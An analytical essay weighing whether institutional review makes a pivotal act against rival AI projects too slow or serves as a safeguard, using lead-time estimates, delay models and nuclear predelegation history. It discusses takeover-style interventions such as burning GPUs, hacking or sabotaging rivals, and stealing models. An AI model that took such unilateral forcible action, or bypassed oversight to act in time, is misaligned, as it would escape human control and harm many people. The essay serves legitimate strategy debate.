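# Institutional delay and pivotal acts: an obstacle or a safeguard?

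## Pivotal acts, pivotal processes and the time a decision takes

In writing on AI safety, a pivotal act is a single decisive step that takes the world out of danger from advanced AI. In the usual example, one company or government uses an AI it trusts to stop everyone else from building an untrustworthy one. Such a step would be very large, probably illegal for a private company, and hard or impossible to undo. The company's board and lawyers, the national government and perhaps its allies would all expect a say beforehand, and their deliberations would take time. Some people who have thought about these plans believe the delay is why they cannot work, while others see it as protection against a terrible mistake.

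### Why one safe AI might not be enough

The idea comes mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on making very capable AI safe. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gives the bluntest version of the argument. Even if one developer builds safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with at least the full range of human intellectual abilities, weaker and weaker actors will become able to build AGI too, because AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading actor has the capability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. If all the big developers hold back, this only delays the problem, unless hardware and software progress stops worldwide. A safe AI that does nothing about the other projects doesn't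 help either. Yudkowsky compares it to a sponge, which is safe but won't prevent a careless laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

The two-year figure is a guess from 2022, not a measurement of the current gap between developers. It also implies a lead of less than two years, because a developer's lead lasts only until the first rival reaches its current capability, and the two years run until the fifth does. If five rivals arrived at even intervals over two years, the first would arrive after about five months, close to the "six months" that Yudkowsky uses elsewhere in the same list.

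He concludes that while only one or a few actors have AGI, they must use it to do something big enough to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. His usual example is burning all the GPUs, the processors on which developers train and run AI. He does not advocate this, but chose it as a mild overestimate of the power required, and because he thinks every act that would work is outside what respectable opinion will discuss. He also thinks that an AI weak enough to be harmless would be too weak to stop the rest of the world, and that if people could do the job without a powerful AI, they could do it today.

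MIRI (2017) had earlier made many of these points in calmer terms, and its term "acute risk period" is still used. It means the time during which some actor could cause a global catastrophe with AI and nothing reliably prevents it. MIRI expected a good outcome to require first an end to this period, probably with the help of an AI that has only the capabilities needed for that job, and then a stable period in which people could work out what long-run future they want. The order matters because MIRI expected irreversible decisions about the long-term future to go catastrophically badly if people made them under strong time pressure. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* describes this as a sketch of what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things went well, not as MIRI's own plan.

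The two steps may not be fully separable. Destroying or seizing the world's AI hardware would do much to determine who holds power afterwards, and whoever did it would be deciding under the same pressure that MIRI thought ruinous.

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) agrees that AGI could cause human extinction if nobody aligns it very carefully with human values. He also agrees that if other projects keep running, one of them will likely build an unsafe AGI, though he would say that "the world", rather than the leading group, allows this. But he rejects the conclusion that the leading group should therefore build weapons against everyone else's hardware. He argues that a company on its way to AGI will probably develop other startling capabilities first, and can show them to influential outsiders who then help to regulate the technology.

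One reader of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* answered that people who favour pivotal acts imagine a world like the present one, where most organisations don't share their worry, and that "humanity should do X" is no plan if nobody can get the United Nations to care. Another wondered whether governments are as slow and incompetent as the advocates assume. Another reply disputed a premise that Critch had conceded, arguing that a safe AI in the lead might protect people through vaccines, deterrence and brokered compromises without shutting anybody down. The question about governments seems to be the central one, because Critch and the people he criticises agree on most of the danger but expect institutions to do different things, and at different speeds.

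### What counts as an act, and what counts as a process

*Pivotal act*, Yudkowsky's entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the strict definition of pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Yudkowsky chose such a long time horizon to stop researchers from stretching the term. He expected them to argue, for instance, that unemployment among truck drivers slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries race to build AI. The word "pivotal" once covered catastrophes as well, but by late 2021 researchers used it only for good events that secure a win or drastically raise its probability.

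Arbital explains the threshold for a pivotal act with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red ones good and black ones fatal, and the dealing continues until an ace turns up. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent is highly desirable but not pivotal. A card that slows the deal by 1 percent isn't pivotal either. In one of the entry's examples, which involves no force against anyone, an AI copies fifty researchers into software and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that one day outside gives each of them about 27 years to work on making AI safe.

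In common use, "pivotal act" has a cruder meaning. The people Critch was arguing with meant that a team with a safe AGI should forcibly shut down all other AGI projects, and he says at least a dozen of them were not joking. The methods need not be violent, and include hacking into competitors' systems, sending tiny robots to destroy chips, driving companies out of business with machine-made media campaigns, and demonstrating a frightening capability and then bargaining.

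The strict and common uses of "pivotal act" each cover acts that the other excludes. The fifty fast researchers satisfy Arbital's definition without stopping anyone. Halting every rival for three years would satisfy the common use, but *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) objects to applying the term to anything that delays AGI for some years or decades. A comment under that post sensibly adds that a delay can be pivotal if a further plan goes with it. If that plan succeeds provided humanity survives six years after AGI arrives, a six-year delay is enough.

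From here on, "pivotal act" means a single large action by one actor that ends or greatly reduces the danger from unsafe AI. I follow common use in specifying a single actor, because institutions would delay that actor's decision. I leave out the billion-year timescale, and the act doesn't have to involve force, although nearly all the disputed cases do.

"Pivotal process" is Critch's term for a change as large as a pivotal act that many institutions bring about, each doing part of it. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) gives the example of an "AI immune system", which combines a far more secure internet with a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if a single institution imposed this network on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies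 separately designed and built the emitters and installed them in their own jurisdictions. Critch asks readers to assume that the network would work, because his interest is in who builds it. He thinks the shared route is safer and more feasible, but doesn't claim that humanity will manage it.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the example sounds milder only because it is vague. He asked who runs the emitters and what happens to a country that refuses to have its computers monitored. Another commenter asked what the system would do if it were in the United States and the suspected rogue AI were in China or Russia. The distinction between act and process does not answer these fair questions, since a process can be as coercive as an act. The certain difference between the two is how many separate bodies have to agree.

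Some people would rather drop the idea of a decisive act. In the comments on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, one reader compares AI to a nuclear power plant. He grants that armed men storming the control room at Chernobyl could have prevented the disaster, but says most of a plant's safety comes from layers of ordinary precautions that keep failures from spreading. His opponent answers that AGI is a new kind of event that destroys the world by default, so general lessons about complex systems are little help, though neither of them has a track record to support his position.

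### Where the time goes

Decision latency is the time between having a capability and having authorisation to use it. Friedman (1948) described a similar delay in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, where he asked whether governments can steady the economy by deciding case by case when to intervene. He divided the delay into the lag between the need for action and its recognition, the lag between recognition and action, and the lag between action and its effects. For a pivotal act, it helps to divide the second lag further, because most of the institutions involved act during it.

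Recognition means that somebody in the laboratory notices what the AI can do and convinces the people in charge. In technical checking, engineers establish that the AI would carry out the act as intended and do nothing else. In legal and executive authorisation, lawyers, a board and very likely a head of government decide whether to allow the act, since breaking into other people's computers or destroying them is ordinarily a crime. Consultation of allies matters because the hardware is in many countries, and a government that learns of the act afterwards may treat it as an attack. Execution runs from the order until the last dangerous project has stopped.

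Strictly, latency ends with authorisation, before execution begins. But a developer with a one-year lead has to fit all five stages into that year, so the lead should be compared with the time they take together, the time budget. Adding up the time for each stage can overstate the total, because lawyers can start work before the engineers finish, or understate it, because a government that demands changes sends the plan back for more testing. Friedman allowed that the recognition lag could be negative if someone forecast the need before it arose, though he thought the record of economic forecasters was too poor to rely on. A developer planning its own next model may be somewhat better placed to forecast than they were.

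An action that comes too late can also do more harm than one that has no effect. Friedman worried that a government deficit meant to revive the economy might take effect only after recovery had begun for other reasons, and so create a new disturbance. Similarly, if an act against rival AI projects came after the rivals had their own AGI, they could retaliate.

### Delay is not the same as review

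None of these durations shows whether anyone is examining the decision carefully. Review is scrutiny that can change or stop a decision, while delay is only the passage of time. A proposal that sits in an official's inbox for six weeks has been delayed but not reviewed, though a sharp colleague with the power to refuse it can give it substantial scrutiny in an afternoon.

Real approval systems combine delay with scrutiny, sometimes with too much delay and too little scrutiny. The US government approves software for its own use through a procedure called the Authorization to Operate. Critics cited by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describe it as slow, duplicative and ineffective. If they are right, the procedure takes officials months and provides little scrutiny.

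A deadline alone doesn't solve this. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its departments to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of public release. Courtney (2026), a US Navy officer, objects that such directives set timelines without fixing the existing gaps in purchasing procedure. Officials could meet a 30-day limit either by eliminating idle waiting or by skipping checks. Buying software is a far smaller matter than a pivotal act, but any promise to decide on one "within a month" would have the same ambiguity.

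### Two readings of the delay

On the obstacle reading, the time budget exceeds any lead a developer is likely to have, so a pivotal act that goes through the proper institutions comes too late, and plans that depend on one fail. On the safeguard reading, the delay is a valuable check, because a rash and irreversible act by a mistaken developer could itself be the catastrophe. Critch writes that a team that finally holds a powerful technology will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut the team down or defend themselves, and will then be hard to stop.

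People hold versions of both views about much more ordinary decisions. In *The 30-Day problem*, a student essay from Oxford's school of government, Enow concedes that years-long purchasing procedures are too slow for the pace of AI, but argues that slow democratic procedures often reveal risks that hurried ones miss. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* warns that if the US government is slow to adopt AI, it may be unable to respond to existential risks from it, but that hasty adoption could also backfire.

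The two readings are compatible because they address different questions. The obstacle reading concerns whether the act can happen in time, which depends on how long the stages take and how long the lead lasts. The safeguard reading concerns whether such an act should be easy to carry out, which depends on how often developers would be wrong, how bad their mistakes would be, and how many of those mistakes a review would catch. If the stages take eighteen months and the lead lasts twelve, the plan fails whether the act would have saved everyone or killed them. If the lead lasts thirty-six months, the plan is feasible, but nobody yet knows whether the eighteen months did any good.

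The conflict starts when someone draws a recommendation from these claims. Someone who wants to shorten the delay because it outlasts the lead must also assume that the act would probably do more good than harm. A person who doubts that can agree that the delay outlasts the lead and still tell developers to stop planning such acts. Wanting to keep the delay because it catches mistakes is reasonable only if waiting is tolerably safe, so that no rival causes a catastrophe while officials deliberate. That assumption is very hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's picture of the acute risk period.

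## The argument that a decision would outlast the lead

The case that a pivotal act would come too late rests on four premises:

1. The leading developer's lead over its nearest rival is short.
2. An institution that answers to a board, a government and the law needs longer than that to authorise a decisive act and carry it out.
3. Nobody can remove the delay.
4. Once the lead is gone, the act no longer works.

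If all four premises are true, a pivotal act that goes through the proper channels fails. This argument is a reconstruction, since no single text seems to state all of it, and the people who supply its parts were mostly arguing for other things. Yudkowsky argues that the lead would be short and that the act must come before it ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives reasons why an organisation that could act might hesitate or decline. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, explain how rivals could end a lead early. None of them estimates how many months an authorisation would take, so the premise about slow institutions has the least evidence.

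Someone might get round the delay through pre-authorisation (permission given in advance) or secrecy, but the calculations below assume that neither is available.

### How long a lead lasts

Yudkowsky's figures date from 2022 and vary within one essay. Besides the five capable rivals within two years, *AGI Ruin* describes Facebook's AI laboratory destroying the world six months after the leader could have, or an open-source group doing so after a year if somebody stops Facebook. Elsewhere it gives the interval as "six months or three years". He evidently wasn't trying to be precise, but a decision that takes seven months would miss a six-month deadline and easily meet a three-year one.

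Better numbers now exist, at least for the gap between publicly available models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 its researchers compared closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average.

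"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch AI's researchers resample the test results many times to gauge the uncertainty, and an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the resamples. If the open model must have a strictly higher score, the lag rises to six months. The gap in scores, which averaged 8 points, also suggests a longer lag. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points represent about seven months of progress.

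Some tests outside the index give similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. This may be because developers of open models tune them harder to the public tests, as Epoch also mentions.

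Some evidence suggests a shorter lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 matched, on a different index, the score that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, although the best closed model was already nine points higher. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that the newest open models could do many of the coding tasks on which the closed developer Anthropic had built its revenue. They may be right that the gap has narrowed in practical use, but that judgement is hard to convert into months. For the lag of open models, six to eight months seems a better guess than four.

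A developer's lead is usually shorter than the lag of open models, though, because it ends when the first rival catches up, and that rival tends to be another closed developer. In Epoch's data, only about three points separated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February. That gap represents two or three months of progress, and the margins of error on the two scores overlap almost entirely.

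Another measure is how long each model stays at the top of the index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives the two longest stays as about a year for GPT-4, after its release in March 2023, and a little over three months for OpenAI's o1. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports a median stay of about seven weeks and 17 changes in the top position since February 2024.

A seven-week lead would leave no time for a board meeting, let alone a treaty, but a model's time in first place can understate or overstate its developer's lead. Developers often displace their own models. In Epoch's list of record-setting reasoning models, for example, OpenAI's o1 follows its o1-mini, and its o3-pro follows its o3. The count restarts with the new model even though no rival has caught up, so the developer's lead can be longer than either model's time in first place. A rival can also match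 the top model without surpassing it, which ends the lead while the leader still holds first place.

Release dates are also an inexact measure of a lead, because developers have their models before the public does. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and selected partners were already using it for that before any public release. The errors cancel if every developer holds its models back for the same time, but if the leader holds back four months longer than its rivals, its true lead is four months longer than the releases suggest. A rival may also have an unreleased model, though, and the leader can't easily find out. A company planning a pivotal act therefore wouldn't know how long it had to act.

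The length of the lead also depends on who is deciding. A company competes with every other company, but the US government could order American developers to stop, so its nearest rivals are foreign. Most of the strongest open models come from Chinese firms. In Epoch's data, the best of these in April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored about 152, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153 five months earlier. Alibaba's closed model from April scored lower than Kimi. A government that controlled all the American laboratories might therefore have a lead of half a year or more, compared with perhaps two or three months for a single company, but it would also take longer to decide.

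All of these measurements assume that progress continues in its present form. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research without human help. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of development into a year, and they think the first mover's advantage might then last for years or indefinitely. If so, current lags are a poor guide to the lead a developer would have during a recursion. But the leader would keep pulling away only if it continued the recursion while its board deliberated. Hendrycks and colleagues regard losing control as the default result of running a recursion at full speed, so a careful institution would want to pause it during that time.

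### A time budget with numbers

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that recognition takes one month, technical checking two, legal and executive authorisation two, consultation of allies one, and execution one. The table shows the month in which each stage would end in two cases, one where the stages follow one another and one where checking, authorisation and consultation all begin as soon as recognition is complete.

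| Stage | Duration in months | End, in sequence | End, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 1 | Month 1 | Month 1 |
| Technical checking | 2 | Month 3 | Month 3 |
| Authorisation | 2 | Month 5 | Month 3 |
| Consultation of allies | 1 | Month 6 | Month 2 |
| Execution | 1 | Month 7 | Month 4 |

If the stages run one after another, the total is seven months, which is longer than nearly every estimate of a single company's lead given above. If the three middle stages run in parallel, the total is four months, because only the longest of them counts. Allies could then take twice as long to consult without adding to the total. Shortening authorisation to two weeks wouldn't reduce it, because the engineers would still need their two months.

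Four months is too optimistic, because lawyers and ministers can't fully assess a plan while engineers are still finding out what the AI would do. Suppose checking turns up a problem at the end of month three and the plan has to change. If authorisation and consultation start again, still in parallel, they add two months and bring the total to six. With an even chance of such a setback, the expected total is five months.

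The assumption that checking would take two months may be the least realistic. *AGI Ruin* points out that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all the GPUs, because people will notice. Engineers would have to judge from safer, weaker trials how an AI would behave when it did the real thing. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone is on course to learn how to do this in time. If he's right, legal review isn't the main obstacle, and a board that decided in an afternoon would only be approving an AI that nobody could show was safe. Blaming institutional delay for the failure of pivotal acts requires believing that the technical problem can be solved within a few months.

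### Spending the lead on safety

A developer may want to use its lead for something else. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt set out plans, lettered A to D, that differ in how much of a lead the people in charge would use to make AI safe. Plan C, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes in detail, is for a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead and has little help from government. In Plan D the company continues regardless, and its safety staff may be unable to stop it.

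Under Plan C, the company keeps improving its AI until the AI could, if trustworthy, take over both AI research and the continuing safety work. By default, the company then pauses and uses most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy. It keeps some of the lead in reserve because the AIs must still deal with competitors after the handover, perhaps by outpacing them, persuading a government to regulate them, sabotaging them, or giving them a method of making AI safe. The roadmap offers no assurance of success and describes takeover by a misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome.

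Several of those endings are pivotal acts, and they come when most of the lead is gone. If a company had a 12-month lead, the longest that Plan C allows, one month of recognition and a nine-month pause would leave two months for authorisation, consultation and execution. Those steps need four months in the budget above, so the act would be two months late.

But other people can also deliberate during a pause. If officials and allies begin their work when the pause begins, they can finish well within the nine months, leaving only execution. The plan then takes 11 months in total, which just fits within the lead. For a company that was going to pause anyway, months of outside review may add no delay. However, the company would have to tell outsiders before it knew whether its AI was fit for the job, and a CEO who wants to stay ahead has little reason to invite them in.

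### How likely the act is to finish in time

So far each stage has had a fixed length, but real decisions vary a lot. Some move quickly because everyone is frightened, and others stall for a year over one objection. A lognormal distribution is a reasonable way to represent this because it rules out negative delays and allows for occasional very long ones. If the median delay is seven months and sigma, which measures the spread, is 0.6, about two-thirds of decisions take between 4 and 13 months. The mean is 8.4 months because the slow cases raise it.

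The probability that the act finishes within a lead of L months is

P = Φ( ln(L / 7) / 0.6 ),

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. For a four-month lead, ln(4/7) is −0.56. Dividing by 0.6 gives −0.93, and about 18 percent of a normal distribution lies below that. The next table gives the result for other leads, and for a median of four months, the total when the stages run in parallel.

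| Lead | Median delay of 7 months | Median delay of 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | under 1% | 6% |
| 4 months | 18% | 50% |
| 6 months | 40% | 75% |
| 12 months | 82% | 97% |
| 24 months | 98% | over 99% |

How feasible the act is therefore depends on the length of the lead. With a lead of seven weeks, the argument that a decision would come too late is very strong. With six months, the act has a 40 percent chance of happening in time, so it is still feasible, and running the stages in parallel nearly doubles that chance. With two years, slow institutions are hardly an obstacle.

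The results for short leads depend heavily on the spread of the delay. With a four-month lead and a median delay of seven months, a sigma of 0.3 gives only a 3 percent chance of a decision in time, and a sigma of 1 gives 29 percent. If the lead is also uncertain, with a median of four months and the same spread as the delay, and the two are independent, the chance rises from 18 to 25 percent, because the leader is sometimes further ahead than expected. Nobody knows the lead and the delay well enough to say that a pivotal act has no chance.

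### Organisations that would decline to act

The calculation assumes that the answer is eventually yes. Bostrom discusses the alternative in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists reasons why a human organisation with a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead large enough to let it dominate the world, might not use it to put the world under a single authority. Its goals may be modest enough that it would gain little from controlling everything. It may follow rules other than maximising its expected gain, including moral rules that forbid certain acts whatever their benefits. It may be confused or uncertain about its position, its members may fail to coordinate, and taking over would have drawbacks.

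Some of these reasons make a decision take longer. An organisation that is unsure of its position will order more tests, and one whose members disagree will hold more meetings. But a board that regards attacking other people's computers as simply forbidden would still refuse if it had another year. If every workable act lies outside respectable opinion, as Yudkowsky himself believes, refusal seems at least as likely as delay.

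Bostrom's list doesn't fully apply here, because he is writing about lasting control of the world and a pivotal act can be narrower. Directors who would never agree to rule the world might agree to disable a few data centres if they believed the alternative was extinction. Still, the estimate should include some chance of refusal. If the institution approves the act half the time, whatever the lead, the 18 percent for a four-month lead falls to 9, and the 98 percent for a 24-month lead falls to 49. Refusal then causes slightly more of the failures than lateness does with the short lead, and nearly all of them with the long one. Faster procedures would do nothing about refusal, which may be the right answer.

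### When a rival catches up

The premise that the act stops working once the lead is gone is plausible for acts of force, because a rival with an equally capable AI could defend its chips, hide some of them, or strike back. The premise is much less plausible for the gentler endings in the Plan C roadmap. A leader that has found a way to make AI safe with few extra resources can give it to competitors who have caught up, and if it really does require few, they will probably use it. This kind of act only requires that nobody has destroyed the world in the meantime.

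The lead may be shorter for the forcible acts than any index suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power would let another move towards a monopoly on advanced AI without responding. They describe responses that escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. They think one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

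Theft and sabotage can both shorten the lead. If a rival steals the leader's trained model, it gains the capability at once, and a six-month lead on the benchmarks drops to roughly zero. Sabotage slows the leader without advancing the rival. Insiders can tamper with training data, and hackers can subtly degrade a training run. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the engineers may not be able to tell an attack from bad luck. That would lengthen the checking stage while the lead was shrinking.

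Delay therefore makes the leader more likely to lose its lead. If a rival had a hypothetical 10 percent chance each month of stealing the model, it would have a 34 percent chance of succeeding within four months and a 52 percent chance within seven. The leader also cannot easily protect itself by building data centres underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that these take three to five times as long to build as ordinary ones, which adds several years, and rivals could sabotage them during construction.

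Theft doesn't always make waiting riskier, though. The Plan C roadmap describes a case where security is bad and Chinese developers advance mainly by copying American models and methods. An American pause would then slow the Chinese developers too, since they would have nothing new to copy, and the roadmap treats such a slowdown as having almost no downside. The leader could deliberate for a long time without falling behind, but it would never be far enough ahead to impose anything by force.

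An obvious reply to the argument is that rivals have slow institutions too. A foreign government that wants to bomb a data centre must notice the project, work out what it can do, find the legal authority and weigh the risk of war. The leader must go through much the same stages, and there is no reason to think they take less time in Beijing than in Washington. Covert theft is probably an exception, because stealing secrets is routine work for an intelligence agency.

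The leader's odds improve greatly if the rival must also deliberate before it can use its AI decisively. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and the rival starts deliberating when it catches up. Suppose also that the two sides' delays are independent and follow the same distribution, with a median of seven months. The leader then finishes before the rival in about 75 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent if it had to finish before the rival caught up. This estimate is generous to the leader, because a rival with an equally capable AI could interfere with the leader's act before completing its own deliberations. But it shows that the argument depends on comparing the leader's delay with the rival's technical progress alone, ignoring the rival's own institutional delay.

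Yudkowsky has an answer to this, because the rival he worries about never decides to destroy anything. In his example, Facebook's laboratory catches up, runs an AI that it wrongly believes to be safe, and everyone dies. The laboratory needs only the authorisation that a company needs to start a training run. Against a careless rival like this, the figure remains 18 percent, and the leader gains time only if the rival's own safety staff slow it down.

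## Whether the delay can be shortened or bypassed

The seven-month estimate is based on officials starting work only after a developer recognises what its AI can do, and on the developer waiting for their answer. A government could instead give permission or rehearse the decision in advance, AI could do much of the staff work, and a developer might not ask for permission at all. All of these can save time, but most do so by removing people who could have refused.

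### Permission in advance

Pre-authorisation, which lets an actor go ahead if stated conditions hold, moves the authorisation stage to before the lead begins, so officials can spend years on it without using up any of the lead.

The United States did this with nuclear weapons in late 1959, when President Eisenhower approved instructions that allowed a few senior commanders to use them without asking him, so that the country could still respond if a Soviet attack on Washington killed him. The instructions, which Burr (2001) describes in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, excluded minor clashes and covered only large attacks, such as a submarine launching missiles at the United States or a major assault on foreign territory that major American forces occupied. A commander's authority ended as soon as he could reach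 the President or a successor. The instructions to the Atlantic commander, which the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* reproduces in part, also required him to authenticate a nuclear attack on the United States, to respect any agreement with a friendly country whose territory he fired from, and to warn bomber crews of a possible recall.

These conditions took a long time to write. The chronology in the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) begins in March 1956, when Eisenhower asked for a policy. He approved guidelines in May 1957, received a full set of instructions in December 1958, and approved the versions for individual commanders about a year later. Only the approval for air defence came quickly. Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons against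 bombers attacking American territory before the end of 1956, probably because a fleet of bombers is easy to recognise and there is little doubt about how to respond. Later documents from the National Security Archive show that presidents would accept almost automatic use in that case but tried to prevent impulsive use in others.

The finished instructions were still risky. They mostly did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks, so the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons against a conventional invasion. Burr writes that Eisenhower had reservations about this but tolerated it because he thought the Soviets would not choose their own destruction. In the Pacific, where headquarters regularly lost contact with Washington, the commander passed his conditional authority to subordinates.

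In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, an aide to President Kennedy, warned that a subordinate commander who couldn't reach the President might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Two years later Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Kennedy nevertheless left the instructions in place, and in March 1964 President Johnson approved essentially the same instructions on McNamara's recommendation. Such permission seems hard to withdraw once given, even for people who think it dangerous.

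Permission for a pivotal act would be much harder to write in advance. Eisenhower's officials knew what a nuclear weapon does, but nobody has seen an AI that can safely shut down every rival project. Nobody can therefore say what using one would look like or what it might damage.

The law professor Eric Posner (2013), in *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11*, describes a trade-off between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, is easy to apply but leaves out things that matter, such as the weather. A standard, such as "drive carefully", takes everything into account but leaves the judgement to whoever applies it. Posner recommends rules for recurring behaviour and standards for unusual behaviour. For a pivotal act, a rule might name a score on some test of AI ability, but the test would probably be out of date before anyone needed it. A standard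 might allow the developer to act "if a rival is about to lose control of its AI and ours can prevent it", which would leave the whole decision to the developer.

The nuclear example also differs from a pivotal act in two ways. First, Eisenhower's instructions covered cases in which the President was dead or out of reach. A developer with a pivotal capability could telephone the White House at any time, so the same instructions would give it no authority. Second, Eisenhower's commanders were to respond to an attack that had already happened, while a pivotal act comes before the catastrophe it is supposed to prevent, when the evidence for it is weakest.

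Recognition, technical checking and execution would still take four months in the earlier budget even if officials managed to write the permission, so it would save no more time than having all the reviewers work in parallel. It would save more if testing forced a change of plan and the permission's wording was broad enough to cover the new plan. The permission would also remove the person who could check the facts on the day and refuse.

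A government might avoid consulting its allies altogether rather than consult them earlier. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, feared that allied governments would learn of the nuclear instructions and then restrict the use of the weapons or try to expel American forces. Eisenhower's solution was to keep the instructions secret. Only six or seven commanders would read them, and each would certify that he had shown them to nobody.

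### Rehearsing the decision

A government can settle in advance who will make a decision in a crisis and how, and leave the decision itself until the crisis comes. The law professor Stephen Holmes (2009), in *In Case of Emergency*, argues that this makes people in a crisis both quicker and more careful. When his daughter was in a coma after a fall, two nurses came in to prepare a transfusion. One read out the blood type on the bag and the other read out the type on the chart, then they swapped and repeated the check. They knew that every second mattered, but they took the time to check because giving the wrong blood can kill. Holmes also cites a study of intensive care units in Michigan, where bloodstream infections fell by two-thirds within three months after the units introduced a five-step checklist.

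Holmes wrote this against the Bush administration's claim that fighting terrorism required freedom from legal restraint. He thinks the claim's proponents confused urgent threats with new ones. People facing an urgent, familiar threat need fixed rules of behaviour, such as washing their hands. If a threat is new but will last for years, there is time to consult, and people need rules about how to decide, such as getting a second opinion before major surgery. He accepts that secrecy and speed may be justified when a government is carrying out a policy, but probably not when it is making one.

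The literary scholar Elaine Scarry reached a similar view in her 2011 book *Thinking in an Emergency*. In *To paraphrase Dr Johnson*, Scarry says that governments often claim falsely that there is no time for ordinary deliberation, when thinking and emergency action are "deeply compatible". One of her examples is Switzerland, which has spent sixty years designing fallout shelters for its whole population. According to a review in The Christian Century, ordinary Swiss people can rehearse a specific task for an emergency. The example shows that a country can prepare widely and in public, but it is weaker evidence about the quality of a decision, because the Swiss have already decided what to do.

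In their 2007 book *Terror in the Balance*, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue instead that courts and legislatures should largely defer to the executive in an emergency. As *How Much Deference Should the President Get in Times of Crisis?* summarises their case, the executive is on average more competent in national security and can act faster, and when it goes wrong there is little reason to expect judges or legislators to improve matters. Posner adds that a hurried legislature may vote on a bill it has not written, debated or even read, and cites the 2008 bank rescue law. If he is right about that law, the formal approval took time but involved very little review.

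Posner also replies to Holmes that protocols work only when an emergency resembles earlier ones. After 11 September 2001, the government didn't know how many more attackers were in the country or what they planned, so it had to invent its rules under threat, largely from secret information. This is a good objection to fixed rules of behaviour, and a pivotal act would be at least as unfamiliar. But it is a much weaker objection to Holmes's rules about how to decide. Without knowing anything about the AI, a government can settle now who must see the test results, who may object and within how many days, and who resolves disagreements.

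The case for deference is weaker here than for terrorism. It relies partly on the executive's trained and experienced security forces, but nobody has experience of shutting down the world's AI projects. It also relies on elections. Posner argues that a president can hide the methods of counterterrorism but not the attacks it fails to stop, so voters can judge the results. Voters can't do much about an irreversible act after it has gone wrong, and they don't elect the heads of AI companies.

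Posner does identify a weakness in preparation: the leader can ignore the procedure. In 2011 the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the President on what the law allows, told President Obama that continuing the military operation in Libya would break the War Powers Act. Obama continued it anyway, relying partly on contrary advice from other officials. Posner concludes that the office helps presidents do what they want rather than restraining them. A determined president could therefore get through the legal part of authorisation in days, with or without a rehearsal.

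For an institution that does follow its procedures, rehearsal would mainly shorten authorisation. It could also shorten recognition if officials already knew what the laboratories were building. Winter and Bullock propose in *Radical Optionality* that governments require AI developers to report on their systems, protect employees who disclose risks, and write legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They warn that if this work starts only when the danger is unmistakable, it will probably be too late. Measures like these don't remove any checks, since officials who hear about a capability sooner have more time to examine it. Neither rehearsal nor these measures would shorten technical checking.

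### Letting AI do the staff work

Some of the delay is labour. Lawyers research and draft, intelligence analysts work out which rivals have what hardware and where, and planners write the operation and its alternatives. An AI powerful enough for a pivotal act could presumably do most of this in hours. It could also design and run many of the engineers' tests, but it couldn't shorten a trial that has to last three weeks. Execution has physical limits too, because if the plan needs new machines, someone has to build the factories, however quickly the AI produces the designs.

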